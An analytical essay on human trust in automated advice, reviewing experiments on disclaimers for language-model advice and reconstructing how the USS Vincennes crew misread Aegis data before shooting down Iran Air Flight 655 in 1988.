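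Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran a larger experiment with a much shorter warning and got the opposite result. They recruited 400 people online and gave each of them two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two pictures of jars whose beans or sweets they had to estimate the number of. Participants answered alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a sentence beginning "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Good and bad advice were about equally common.

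On the LSAT questions, people who saw this disclaimer followed less wrong advice (44 percent versus 56) and slightly more correct advice (71 percent versus 66). Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by dividing the rate for correct advice by the rate for wrong advice, and this ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62. They also tested highlighting the words with the highest model uncertainty, and giving advice that implied an answer without stating it. Neither improved the ratio significantly.

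The two measures from signal detection theory show the contrast between these experiments more clearly. As before, d′ is the ability to tell correct advice from wrong, and a higher c means a stronger tendency to reject advice. The values below are calculated from each group's average rates.

| | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, short introduction | 81% | 56% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
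| Puzzles, text on ChatGPT's limits | 63% | 49% | 0.37 | −0.15 |
| LSAT, no disclaimer | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| LSAT, disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |

The levels are not comparable across the two experiments, because Bo and colleagues leave out cases in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer, while the students gave no first answer. The changes within each experiment are more informative. The text on ChatGPT's limits made the students more likely to reject recommendations and, if anything, worse at telling good ones from bad. The disclaimer barely changed people's general willingness to follow advice, but they became better at choosing which advice to follow.

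One possible reason is that the disclaimer told people to verify the advice, and they had just worked through the LSAT question themselves, so they had something to check it against. These conditions were close to ideal for a reminder that works by prompting people to check. The students, by contrast, saw the puzzle and ChatGPT's answer together and had to accept or reject the answer first. Those who took longer to decide were no better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, and rejected more of both. This explanation is speculative because the experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and warnings.

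The evidence that the disclaimer helped is weak. In the jar task, people who saw it moved less far towards the model's estimate but were no better at choosing when to move. The disclaimer did not significantly improve final accuracy on either task. The improvement in the LSAT ratio had a p-value of 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 25. The results table contains 36 comparisons, so some results like this would be expected by chance. Bo and colleagues add that people may stop noticing a fixed disclaimer after seeing it many times, as they do with alarms. A review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), calls their experiment the most direct evidence to date that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That description fits the jar task better than the LSAT questions, where people did behave differently.

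Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which written warnings helped. In Chiang and Yin (2021), people followed an AI's wrong advice less after reading a short text cautioning that it performed worse on unfamiliar data. This warning was more specific than a general one because it told people when to expect errors. In Morrill and Noetel (2023), a five-minute text about AI reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Longer teaching may help more. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a course in AI literacy improved students' use of a language model in a science task, though a course conveys much more than a reminder.

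A direct appeal for scepticism did worse. Peters and Visser had argued that users need a healthy amount of distrust, and Peters later tested the idea with Ingrid Scharlau in *Interacting with fallible AI*. According to TRR 318, the German research centre behind the project, participants in two experiments classified images with advice from an AI. The researchers deliberately lowered the quality of the advice during each experiment, so scepticism became more appropriate. Calls for scepticism still did not improve participants' performance and tended to worsen it. If people can't benefit from distrust even when a machine is deteriorating, they are unlikely to benefit from it when the machine is working well.

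Other warnings have had no measurable effect. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short passages about finance, health and AI, some with a disclaimer and some without. People's ratings of how much the disclaimer had influenced them did not differ significantly whether it was absent, in small type, in bold or in a banner. This result is weak evidence because participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, so the ratings can hardly have measured its effect. Todkar also quotes a participant who took the disclaimer as a sign that the AI knew its limits and so became more confident in the information. A warning can evidently raise some readers' trust, though one comment doesn't show how often.

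### How far the evidence supports the claim about reminders

The experiments give good evidence that people who see a machine err may stop using it even when it is still the better choice. Words alone can also change how much people rely on a machine. The cadets had seen no errors, but one sentence about testing roughly halved how often they took advice. That sentence described an unfinished system, though, and a reminder that a proven system can fail gives an operator much less reason for doubt.

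There is far less evidence that reminders make people reject correct output. It comes mainly from the 36 Estonian students, and results from the disclaimer on the LSAT questions suggest the opposite. A general warning may therefore lead to undertrust, do nothing, or prompt useful checking. The experiments are too few and too different for anyone to know which effect is most common or predict how a given crew will respond.

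These experiments are also a poor guide to reliable machines. The advice in the aircraft experiments, the LSAT questions and the puzzles was right only about half the time, because researchers need plenty of wrong advice to measure overreliance. The same change in behaviour would cause more errors with a better machine. If ChatGPT had been right on 95 puzzles in 100, and the students had accepted and rejected its answers at the same rates, those with the short introduction would have made about 22 errors and those with the text on its limits about 39. It is unknown whether people would behave the same way with a machine that good.

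A proper test would take trained operators and a machine with a strong record, give a random half of the operators a general reminder that the machine can fail, and count the correct outputs that each half rejected. None of the experiments described here does this. So even if a crew had heard before an accident that its system could fail, we could not presume from that alone that the crew undertrusted it.

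## What did Aegis show the USS Vincennes crew, and why did they report the opposite?

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation of the shootdown, and his report is the main record of it. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) compares the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily and sending only an identification code of a type that both civil and military aircraft use, but several of the crew said that it was descending and had sent a military code.

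We have better evidence of what Aegis recorded than of what the crew said. Engineers at a Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, recovered the radar track second by second, along with the buttons many operators pressed. They could not extract data from the consoles of the captain and his closest advisers. Fogarty's list of recorded voice circuits also leaves out the internal one on which men reported the descent, so we know what the crew told one another mainly from what they remembered days later.

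### From take-off to launch

US warships were protecting oil tankers in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War, and on 2 July Iranian gunboats had attacked a Danish merchant ship. At about 06:15 on 3 July (times are in GMT, three and a half hours behind Iran), gunboats fired on a Vincennes helicopter. The cruiser and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery closed on the boats and opened fire at 06:43. During the fight the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters. One of its guns jammed at 06:50. To aim the other gun, the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell off desks in the Combat Information Center, the room from which the crew directed the fighting.

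The officers also expected trouble from the air. Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter to the airfield at Bandar Abbas the week before, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. An Iranian P-3 patrol aircraft about 60 miles to the west was well placed to guide an attack. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had attacked another US warship, the USS Stark, and killed 37 sailors.

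Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas at 06:47, 27 minutes late. Airliners and military aircraft shared the airfield. The Vincennes detected the flight within the minute from 47 nautical miles away. The identification supervisor, a petty officer, checked the airline schedule but found no match. The airliner was on its usual route, 3 to 4 miles off the centre line of a corridor 20 miles wide. It was climbing towards 14,000 feet and heading almost straight for the ship.

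From 06:49 the Vincennes broadcast warnings to the aircraft. A separate inquiry by the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) counted 11 warnings from two US ships. Seven went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The other four, on the civil distress frequency, did not name the flight. Some gave the aircraft's ground speed, about 350 knots, but the pilots' instruments would have shown about 300. ICAO concluded the pilots probably thought the calls were meant for the P-3. Fogarty thought they were probably not listening to the distress frequency.

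At 06:50 the identification supervisor announced a possible F-14. About a minute later, the captain's air-defence adviser told headquarters that the ship meant to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. An officer who saw that the aircraft was slowly climbing jumped up and said it might be commercial, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. At 20 miles Rogers held his fire because the ship had picked up no radar signals confirming that the aircraft was a fighter. He turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later, and the first hit the airliner at 06:54:43.

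| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Recorded speed (knots) | What the crew said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | 334 | Announced: military code, possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | 350 | Radio warning: 7,000 feet, 350 knots |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | 360 | Radio warning: 10,000 feet, 360 knots |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | 371 | Remembered later: 7,700 or 7,800 feet |
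| 06:54:00 | 12 | 12,370 | 380 | Radio warning: 385 knots. Remembered later: altitude falling |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | 385 | Remembered later: figures from 6,000 to 10,000 feet |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | 383 | Written report that day: 7,800 feet and descending, 445 knots |

The radio warnings are the best evidence of what operators were reading, because tape recorders captured them as they happened. Until the aircraft was 20 miles away, about a minute and a half before launch, the warnings gave a rising altitude that matched the radar. Fogarty concluded that the altitudes passed to Rogers were also correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at roughly 06:53:45. The altitude error therefore arose in roughly the last 20 seconds before Rogers turned the firing key. The last warning still gave the correct speed.

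Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially gave the public the crew's version, saying that the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, travelling at more than 500 miles an hour, and flying outside its normal corridor. In *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, the Los Angeles Times compared these claims with Fogarty's findings and showed that all three were wrong.

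### What Aegis measured and what it displayed

The ship's radar measured the aircraft's distance, direction and speed. The altitude on the consoles came from the aircraft's transponder for the first three minutes, while the aircraft was low, and from the radar after that. The altitude readings from these two independent sources rose throughout the flight. The last transponder reading, a few seconds before the missile hit, was 12,900 feet.

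To see these numbers, an operator had to select a track. A small read-out on his console then listed the track's course, speed, altitude, distance and identification codes. The senior officers also had four large screens, each 42 inches square, that mapped the positions of ships and aircraft. Operators could label any track on these screens, but the screens could not show altitude in real time.

The display Rogers was watching, which he had set to follow the gunboats, did not show altitude. He did not usually use his own read-out, because he thought his operators were better trained to read it. His air-defence adviser had a read-out directly in front of him but did not look at it, and instead passed on what he heard. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region and wrote an endorsement of Fogarty's report, says a quick look at the adviser's read-out would have shown the altitude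 increasing.

Consoles in the room showed the correct altitude, but crew members told Rogers the wrong one. Any argument that undertrust played a part must therefore be about the men who could see the altitude on those consoles.

### Did Aegis ever identify the aircraft?

Operators labeled Flight 655 by hand. One marked it "unknown assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast, because standing orders required that label for every track that originated in Iran. At 06:50 another typed "F-14" onto the large screen. Some later accounts say Aegis identified the flight as a civilian aircraft, and others say it identified the flight as an F-14, but Fogarty's report supports neither. Crowe wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this was a matter for human judgment.

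Aegis could assign some identities by itself, using rules that the crew switched on. The only rule the declassified text describes marked a track as an assumed enemy if it was above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots. No airliner of this kind flies that high or that fast, so the rule did not apply to Flight 655. Aegis also could not have identified the track as an Airbus, because the radar operators could not judge an aircraft's size.

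Both mistaken accounts are easy to explain. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code in one of several modes. Military aircraft use Mode II, and all aircraft can use Mode III. The Bandar Abbas tower had assigned Flight 655 the Mode III code 6760. Aegis recorded that code throughout the flight, which a later writer could mistake for a finding that the aircraft was civilian. But the code was only weak evidence of that, because US ships had seen Iranian military aircraft use Mode III too. Crist called the "F-14" label in Aegis a "positive, authoritative identification", but a sailor had entered it.

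Aegis showed that the aircraft was climbing at a moderate speed and transmitting an ordinary transponder code, and the crew had to decide what this meant. They had no all-clear from the system to reject, unlike the operator in the invented warship example.

The Navy's reviewers disagreed about whether better use of the Aegis data would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 label, the track would still have been an assumed enemy that was closing on the ship and ignoring warnings, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe also doubted that the report of a descent was decisive, while Crist thought it may have been pivotal. If Crowe was right, a crew that trusted Aegis completely could still have shot down Flight 655.

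### How the false military code arose

The identification supervisor took the military code from a separate device, the remote control indicator. This device displayed IFF replies from whatever distance its operator had set, without matching them to a particular track. When the supervisor selected Flight 655 at take-off, he set the device to the area around Bandar Abbas. He left the track selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but the device still accepted replies from the area around Bandar Abbas. The supervisor would have had to move that area by hand to follow the aircraft.

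A military aircraft standing at Bandar Abbas could therefore have sent the reply he saw. It was Mode II, code 1100, and the device showed it only briefly. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code. A ship more than 40 miles away would not usually receive a signal from an aircraft on the ground, but that day layers in the atmosphere were carrying radio signals unusually far along the surface. Crist found this explanation plausible but said nobody could verify where the signal came from. Technicians who checked the IFF antenna after the shootdown also found that one of its 16 phase shifters, which steer the beam, had no power. Fogarty's experts thought the fault was minor, although it could have let in occasional stray replies.

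The main console read-outs did match codes to tracks, and Aegis held only the code 6760 for Flight 655. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed reports about tracks over the internal circuit, queried the aircraft again after the announcement and got only a Mode III reply. He still believed it was an F-14. A fighter can send both a Mode III reply and the earlier one, so his belief does not show that he dismissed a correct output.

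The supervisor believed a reading that was probably genuine but attached it to the wrong aircraft, and others believed him. None of this required distrust of a machine. If anything, they trusted one brief reply too much. Later recollections made the error look better supported than it was. Two other men recalled seeing code 1100 on their own displays, although Aegis never linked it to the track. At least two men and the ship's written report gave the airliner's Mode III code as 6675 instead of 6760. Fogarty attributes this to imperfect recall, but people who misremember a four-digit code independently seldom arrive at the same wrong one, so the men had probably picked it up from one another or from a common source.

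### Scenario fulfilment and stress

Crowe called the false report of a descent by far the most puzzling mistake. Because the tapes and the testimony disagreed sharply, Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They proposed scenario fulfilment, the fitting of incoming evidence to an event that one already expects. On this account, the information coordinator became convinced from the military code that an F-14 was beginning an attack, and he unconsciously distorted the data to fit because an attacking fighter would be expected to dive.

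There is good evidence that he was convinced and agitated. He testified that he reminded the officers of the approaching aircraft at every gap on the circuit, in case the gunboats distracted them, and towards the end he was yelling. The tapes show other signs of strain. The air defence coordinator, who was new to the post, pressed "engage" four times when the system was prompting him to select a weapon. Meanwhile, another operator pressed the button to request a fire-control radar more than 20 times.

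These signs of strain also help explain why nobody corrected the coordinator. Fogarty concluded that the coordinator saw the air-defence officer as weak and inexperienced and began to act as a leader himself, and that everyone accepted his reports. Crowe notes that three other men supported the claim that the aircraft was descending, but they may not have reached that conclusion independently. One man who remembered hearing that the aircraft had dropped 5,000 or 6,000 feet was sitting at a console with no altitude read-out.

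Expectation alone does not explain why the false reports came late. The crew had believed the aircraft was an F-14 since 06:50, yet for more than three minutes they read and broadcast its correct, rising altitudes while calling it an Iranian fighter. Something else must have changed near the end, and the pressure of an imminent decision is an obvious candidate. Sailors on the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, had also heard the Vincennes report an F-14, but they saw the aircraft climbing, and two of them judged it to be a commercial flight. Unlike the Vincennes, the Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading straight for it.

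The diagnosis is also partly circular. The two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed and inferred a mental process largely from the mismatch they had come to explain. Stress and expectation make a false report more likely, but they are not enough to determine which slip produced this one.

The coordinator reported a falling altitude as though he were reading it from the display. He gave no sign of thinking that the display showed a climb but was wrong, so his error does not appear to be undertrust. Scenario fulfilment can look like undertrust because both involve ignoring correct data.

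### An altitude with no direction

The read-out showed altitude only as a number. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to remember one reading and compare it with a later one. In its last minutes Flight 655 gained roughly 300 feet every ten seconds, so two readings ten seconds apart would have been something like 12,400 and 12,700 feet. An operator could easily have missed that change during a battle.

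Crowe and the Defense Secretary, Frank Carlucci, watched a partial reconstruction of the shootdown on a mock-up of the system. Crowe then recommended that the Navy look at ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Carlucci announced display changes and psychological tests for Aegis operators, so the Pentagon acted on both explanations. The engineer Matt Jaffe says he had argued for a rate-of-change indicator for altitude. If so, at least one person had noticed that it was missing, though his account is not evidence of what any operator saw that morning.

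Fogarty calls Aegis's performance excellent and says it worked as designed. *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, warns that this is a narrow idea of success, because software can meet every technical requirement and still not meet its users' needs. The altitude display is an example.

The lack of an indicator showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending explains why an error could go uncorrected for half a minute, but it explains less convincingly how the error began. It should have left these men unsure, yet they were certain. It also doesn't explain why anyone would see 7,800 feet when the display read 11,000 or more, since a single glance would have shown that 7,800 was wrong. This explanation doesn't involve distrust either.

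### Distance read as altitude

Fogarty suggests the coordinator may have made a simpler mistake, either calling out only the distance, which listeners took for altitude, or looking at the wrong number on his read-out. Calls of "eleven", then "ten", then "nine", meant as miles, would sound like altitudes of 11,000, 10,000 and 9,000 feet.

The numbers fit this idea even better than Fogarty points out. At 06:54:00 the aircraft was 12 miles away at 12,370 feet, so its distance in miles and its altitude in thousands of feet were both about 12. Anyone who switched from one number to the other then would have heard a smooth change from climb to descent, with no jump to reveal the mistake. Crist writes that the reported descent was 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly the rate people would hear if they mistook miles for thousands of feet. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet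 when it was 10 miles away.

Mistaking the distance for the altitude would also explain why the error came so late. When the aircraft was 20 miles away at 10,000 feet, the two numbers were too different to confuse. Crist argued that the coordinator was not reading his display at all, because it showed a steady climb. That objection holds only if he was reading the altitude. He could instead have read the distance correctly and called it the altitude.

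The timing casts doubt on any account in which the coordinator's reports changed the outcome. He testified that he reported falling altitude at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at 9. According to the tapes, the aircraft was between 11 and 12 miles away when Rogers turned the key. If the coordinator remembered the distances correctly, he first reported a fall at about that moment or just after it. Crowe puts the first report 20 to 30 seconds earlier. Without a recording of the circuit, nobody can settle the question.

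The slip also doesn't explain all of what other men remembered. One operator said the aircraft began to descend between 25 and 20 miles, where Aegis recorded it climbing from 8,400 to about 10,000 feet. Others recalled speeds of 445 or 450 knots, but the recorded speed never exceeded 385.

Several people also remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty has a good explanation for at least one of them, the air controller supervisor. Aegis was still tracking the wreckage when it fell through that height, about 33 seconds after the missile hit, and a man who saw the number then could later have remembered seeing it before the launch. This would explain the memories, but not a report of descent made while the aircraft was still flying.

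Like the supervisor's mistake with the military code, this would be a misreading and not a sign of distrust.

### The second aircraft

A different reconstruction starts with the track number that identified the airliner on the ships' displays. The Vincennes first reported Flight 655 as track 4474 over Link 11, the data link warships use to share what they detect. At 06:48 the Sides reported the same aircraft as track 4131. Aegis recognised that the two tracks were one aircraft, kept the number 4131 and dropped 4474. Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain, argued in the master's thesis *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992) that what happened to 4474 could explain much of the conflict between the tapes and the crew's accounts. The thesis supports Rogers's view that there was a problem with track numbers and that another aircraft was involved.

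According to Fogarty's timeline, a British warship, HMS Manchester, joined the data link at 06:51 and used the number 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles to the south-east. After that, an operator who typed in 4474 to check on the airliner would have received correct data about the wrong aircraft. At least one man on the Vincennes did select that number. At 06:52 his console showed, for five seconds, an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots and at more than 11,000 feet.

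The airliner never flew at 445 to 450 knots, but several of the crew remembered that it did, and the ship's written report listed 445. Confusing distance with altitude cannot produce a wrong speed, but reading data from the second aircraft could. The memories of an early descent, at 20 to 25 miles, also date from the minute when the second aircraft had the airliner's old track number.

Fogarty considered and dismissed a track number problem, but apparently not the reuse of 4474. He concluded that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, which does not rule out a different aircraft having taken over 4474.

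Still, the second aircraft does not easily explain the reports that came just before the launch. Aegis dropped track 4474 by about 06:53:45, roughly 40 seconds after the operator had selected it. Anyone who asked for 4474 in the last 20 seconds before Rogers turned the key would probably have found nothing. The information coordinator also knew the new number, 4131. He remembered that it had changed while the aircraft was more than 30 miles away, and he used it at 06:51 in a report to an aircraft carrier. Fogarty's timeline gives only one altitude for the second aircraft, so it does not establish that the aircraft was descending. Because the engineers had no data from the senior officers' consoles, nobody can check whether Rogers or his adviser looked up the old number.

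Dotterway tested the idea by interviewing Rogers and by using regression and graphs to compare the altitudes, speeds and distances that witnesses recalled with the recorded data. She concluded that the crew failed to tell two aircraft apart and that stress mattered less than the Navy had thought. The method's weakness is that it treats the crew's memories as measurements. Some are certainly wrong, and men who had talked to one another could produce a consistent pattern without having seen a second aircraft. Rogers also had an obvious interest in an explanation that made his crew's reports accurate.

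Both slips could have happened. Reading the second aircraft's data could explain the remembered speed and the early descent, and confusing distance with altitude could explain the final calls. Neither is proven. But an operator misled by the old track number would have trusted Aegis and acted on its data without noticing that the data described another aircraft.

### The adviser who did not look

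The closest thing to evidence of undertrust comes from the air-defence adviser. He told the investigators he had realised that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with the men who reported a falling altitude, considered them reliable, and said he had no reason to doubt them.

The full remark suggests that he trusted the colleagues who were supposed to read the display for him, though its first half alone could suggest that he distrusted the display. He had little time to check their work, because he was advising Rogers on the aircraft while also making the ship's radio reports to headquarters on both the air and surface fights. Fogarty concluded that this double job reduced his ability to judge the aircraft's flight and identity for himself.

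He might still have avoided the read-out because he thought it unreliable, but neither Fogarty nor Crist quotes him complaining about Aegis. Writers who believe the crew doubted the system have therefore looked for the cause in what the Navy had taught the crew before that day.

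## Had the Navy taught the Vincennes crew to doubt Aegis?

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue that the Navy had trained its crews to be sceptical of Aegis. Most of the brief is about excessive trust in machines. The Vincennes is the only case in which they blame a bias against automation, which they attribute to this training.

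Their evidence comes from a comparison with Patriot, the US Army's system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. The argument has four steps:

1. Aegis and Patriot can do much the same things without human help.
2. Army doctrine and training favoured the machine's decisions.
3. Navy doctrine, staffing and training favoured decisions by people.
4. Each service had the kind of accident that its preference would lead us to expect. Patriot crews accepted wrong output and shot down friendly aircraft, while the Vincennes crew failed to accept correct output and shot down an airliner.

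The comparison is clever. If two services make opposite mistakes with nearly the same machine, the cause may well be how each service uses it.

Aegis and Patriot appear similar in the descriptions Kahn and colleagues give. In both systems, operators can identify each track themselves or let the computer do it by preset rules. Both can also pick out threats and leave the firing to a person, or fire by themselves unless somebody stops them. Kahn and colleagues take their description of Patriot from a 1987 Army manual, but they take their description of Aegis from a 1991 training manual and a 2003 thesis, so it may not match what the Vincennes carried in 1988. The similarity also matters less because the crew used neither automatic identification nor automatic firing against Flight 655. Sailors labelled the airliner by hand, and Captain Rogers turned the firing key himself.

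### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Board found a series of failures, "some human and some machine", and faulted the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. It also noted that the Army preferred the automatic mode because it was faster. The Army had made automatic engagement the default in a 2002 manual.

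John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's study of the human factors in the shootdowns, is more critical. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that the Army trusted the system naively and did not prepare its crews to supervise it. Training relied too much on rote drills. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot seemed to do well, the Army reduced the training and experience of its crews. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 ballistic-missile engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft, a record that does not justify unquestioning trust.

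The Tornado is therefore a good example of overtrust, but the F-18 is a weaker one. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders no longer fully trusted Patriot, so they kept the launchers on standby to get a second look before it fired. Electromagnetic interference then made the radar report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes that the missile found no target where it expected one and homed in on the F-18 instead. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot what that mode would do.

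Hawley's history also weakens the contrast between the services. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. They first used that mode in combat in 1991, and its apparent success changed the Army's attitude. In 1988, the Army was probably still cautious about letting Patriot fire by itself. Kahn and colleagues compare the Navy of 1988 with the Army of 2003, and the two services may have differed much less in any one year. The Army's change also shows that a service's attitude to a machine can reverse within a few years. This matters because the main evidence about the Navy is not from 1988 either.

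Even if every date were right, three shootdowns could not establish the fourth step. Kahn and colleagues chose the accidents knowing how each had turned out, and the crews faced very different situations. A fair test would count how often each service's crews wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected their systems' output over many exercises and engagements. *Machine Failing* also offers a rival explanation that has little to do with doctrine. It treats both the Patriot shootdowns and the Vincennes as cases in which officials' and contractors' choices about software development were central.

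### A manual from 1991

Kahn and colleagues quote a training manual by R. Stephen Howard, *Combat systems and weapons department management*, as evidence of what the Navy taught. Howard warns that IFF equipment may not be working properly. If a contact gives no IFF reply, he advises sending as many air units as possible to it. If time is short and the contact still hasn't given the correct reply, he writes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

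The Navy issued this manual in September 1991, more than three years after the shootdown, so nobody on the Vincennes could have read it beforehand. It might repeat older teaching, but Kahn and colleagues cite no Aegis manual from before the accident. The Navy had certainly written about the weaknesses of IFF by then, in *Radar Recognition Systems*, a guide that predates Aegis by decades. Its section on the limitations of IFF includes problems with the equipment and with how radio signals travel. The Vincennes crew may well have learned that IFF can fail. But such a warning applies to any ship that uses IFF and gives no reason to doubt the altitude that Aegis measured by radar.

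Howard's advice also tells crews what to do when a reply is missing, whereas Aegis received a reply from Flight 655 throughout its flight. One could stretch the passage to cover the airliner by saying that no civil aircraft can send the "correct" reply of a friendly warplane. A crew that followed this reading would have fired because of a rule about unidentified aircraft, without rejecting anything Aegis displayed.

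Distrust of IFF should make a crew slower to assume that a silent aircraft is an enemy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that friendly and enemy aircraft are equally common, that enemies never send the correct reply, and that the equipment picks up the replies of 95 friendly aircraft in 100. Out of 200 aircraft, 5 friendly aircraft and 100 enemies would seem silent, so a silent aircraft would be an enemy 95 percent of the time. If the equipment picked up only 60 replies in 100, 40 friendly aircraft would seem silent, and the figure would fall to 71 percent. Howard tells crews to treat a silent aircraft as an enemy anyway, presumably because they could lose the ship by waiting, so his rule reflects fear of an attack more than doubt about the equipment.

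The warning might even have helped on 3 July. The identification supervisor announced a possible F-14 after his remote control indicator briefly showed a military code, which never reappeared. A crew that took seriously the warning that IFF can mislead would have had reason to question that code, and more doubt about the device could have saved the airliner.

Kahn and colleagues also quote the end of Howard's overview of Aegis, where he tells sailors that their duties are "many and complex" and that they should train until their actions become "almost second nature". They take this as a sign that the Navy put responsibility on people. It is, but Howard doesn't tell sailors there how far to trust the machine, and his advice on training sounds much like the rote drills that critics blamed for the Army's overtrust.

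Their description of the staffing is accurate. Several sailors take part in identifying a track on an Aegis ship, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. But a navy can trust every altitude on the display and still want an officer to decide what the aircraft is, because the machine cannot. Admiral Crowe gave that reason for leaving the identification of aircraft types to human judgment.

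### What the Navy demonstrably taught

There is much better evidence that the Navy had prepared the crew to expect an attack. After the Iraqi strike on the USS Stark in 1987, commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement. According to Crowe's endorsement of Fogarty's report, these rules emphasised that ships did not have to wait to be shot at. In June 1988 the regional command sent the Vincennes separate messages about Iranian aircraft behaving more aggressively, aircraft modified to attack ships, and F-14s arriving at Bandar Abbas. The ship had standing instructions to label every track from Iran as an assumed enemy, a rule that General Crist ordered corrected after the shootdown.

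Sailors who had absorbed these lessons could easily have mistaken an airliner for an attacker without doubting any equipment. Their training did include the possibility of a mistake, since their drills had featured a hostile aircraft approaching amid commercial air traffic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*. The newspaper adds that the crew in the Combat Information Center was young and inexperienced in combat. Inexperience could make people trust a machine too little or too much, so it doesn't support either reading.

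Two official reactions to the accident also suggest that commanders expected officers to consult Aegis. The air-defence adviser did not look at the read-out in front of him before telling Rogers that the aircraft was descending. Crist complains that he did this "despite all of his training" and relied instead on one or two petty officers. That complaint would make little sense if the Navy had taught its officers not to trust the read-out. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that an officer also faced a proposed letter of censure for not adequately verifying what he passed to the captain, though Defense Secretary Carlucci withdrew it.

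### How the crew treated the system

No quoted testimony shows what the crew thought of Aegis before the shootdown, so we have to infer it from what they did. For most of the engagement they acted as if they believed their displays. They read the aircraft's speed and altitude from the system and broadcast them in warnings. After someone announced an F-14, the tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft's transponder again. Rogers held his fire at 20 miles partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar, though that information did not come from Aegis's own radar. None of this proves that the crew trusted Aegis, because people can rely on a system they barely trust. But if training had made the crew habitually sceptical, we would expect them to have behaved differently.

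Their testimony supports the same conclusion. In explaining the disaster, crew members defended their reports by recalling that their displays had shown a low altitude or a military code. They did not say that Aegis was wrong. This is only moderate evidence, because by the end of the investigation the tapes had shown that Aegis was right, and admitting that they had disbelieved it would have looked bad.

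Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reports that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the shootdown would ruin the reputation of Aegis, which was already controversial. If a sailor had complained about the displays in June 1988, investigators might not have been eager to record it. The lack of recorded complaints therefore counts against undertrust, but not decisively.

### The case for too much trust

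By contrast, Kania (2018) writes in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* that Aegis wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter jet and that the crew trusted the system too much to challenge it, partly because its interface was complicated. She treats the Vincennes accident and the Patriot shootdowns as examples of the same failure, while Kahn and colleagues use Aegis and Patriot as examples of opposite failures.

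Kania's account starts with a factual error. A sailor, not Aegis, labelled the aircraft an F-14, so the crew could not have been deferring to the system when they accepted that label. A weaker version of her claim fits better. The supervisor trusted the military code on his indicator, and the coordinator kept believing the aircraft was an F-14 after a new query returned only a code that civil aircraft also use. That result and the aircraft's climb were contrary evidence, which Jovchevski and colleagues require before calling an error automation bias. However, the main mistake was matching a probably genuine signal to the wrong aircraft.

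The large screens may have made the mistake more convincing. After an operator typed "F-14", the label appeared with the track on a display that officers used to follow the battle, and anyone who saw it could have mistaken a colleague's guess for the system's finding. But the supervisor had also announced the identification aloud, so we can't tell whether seeing it on a screen made anyone more confident.

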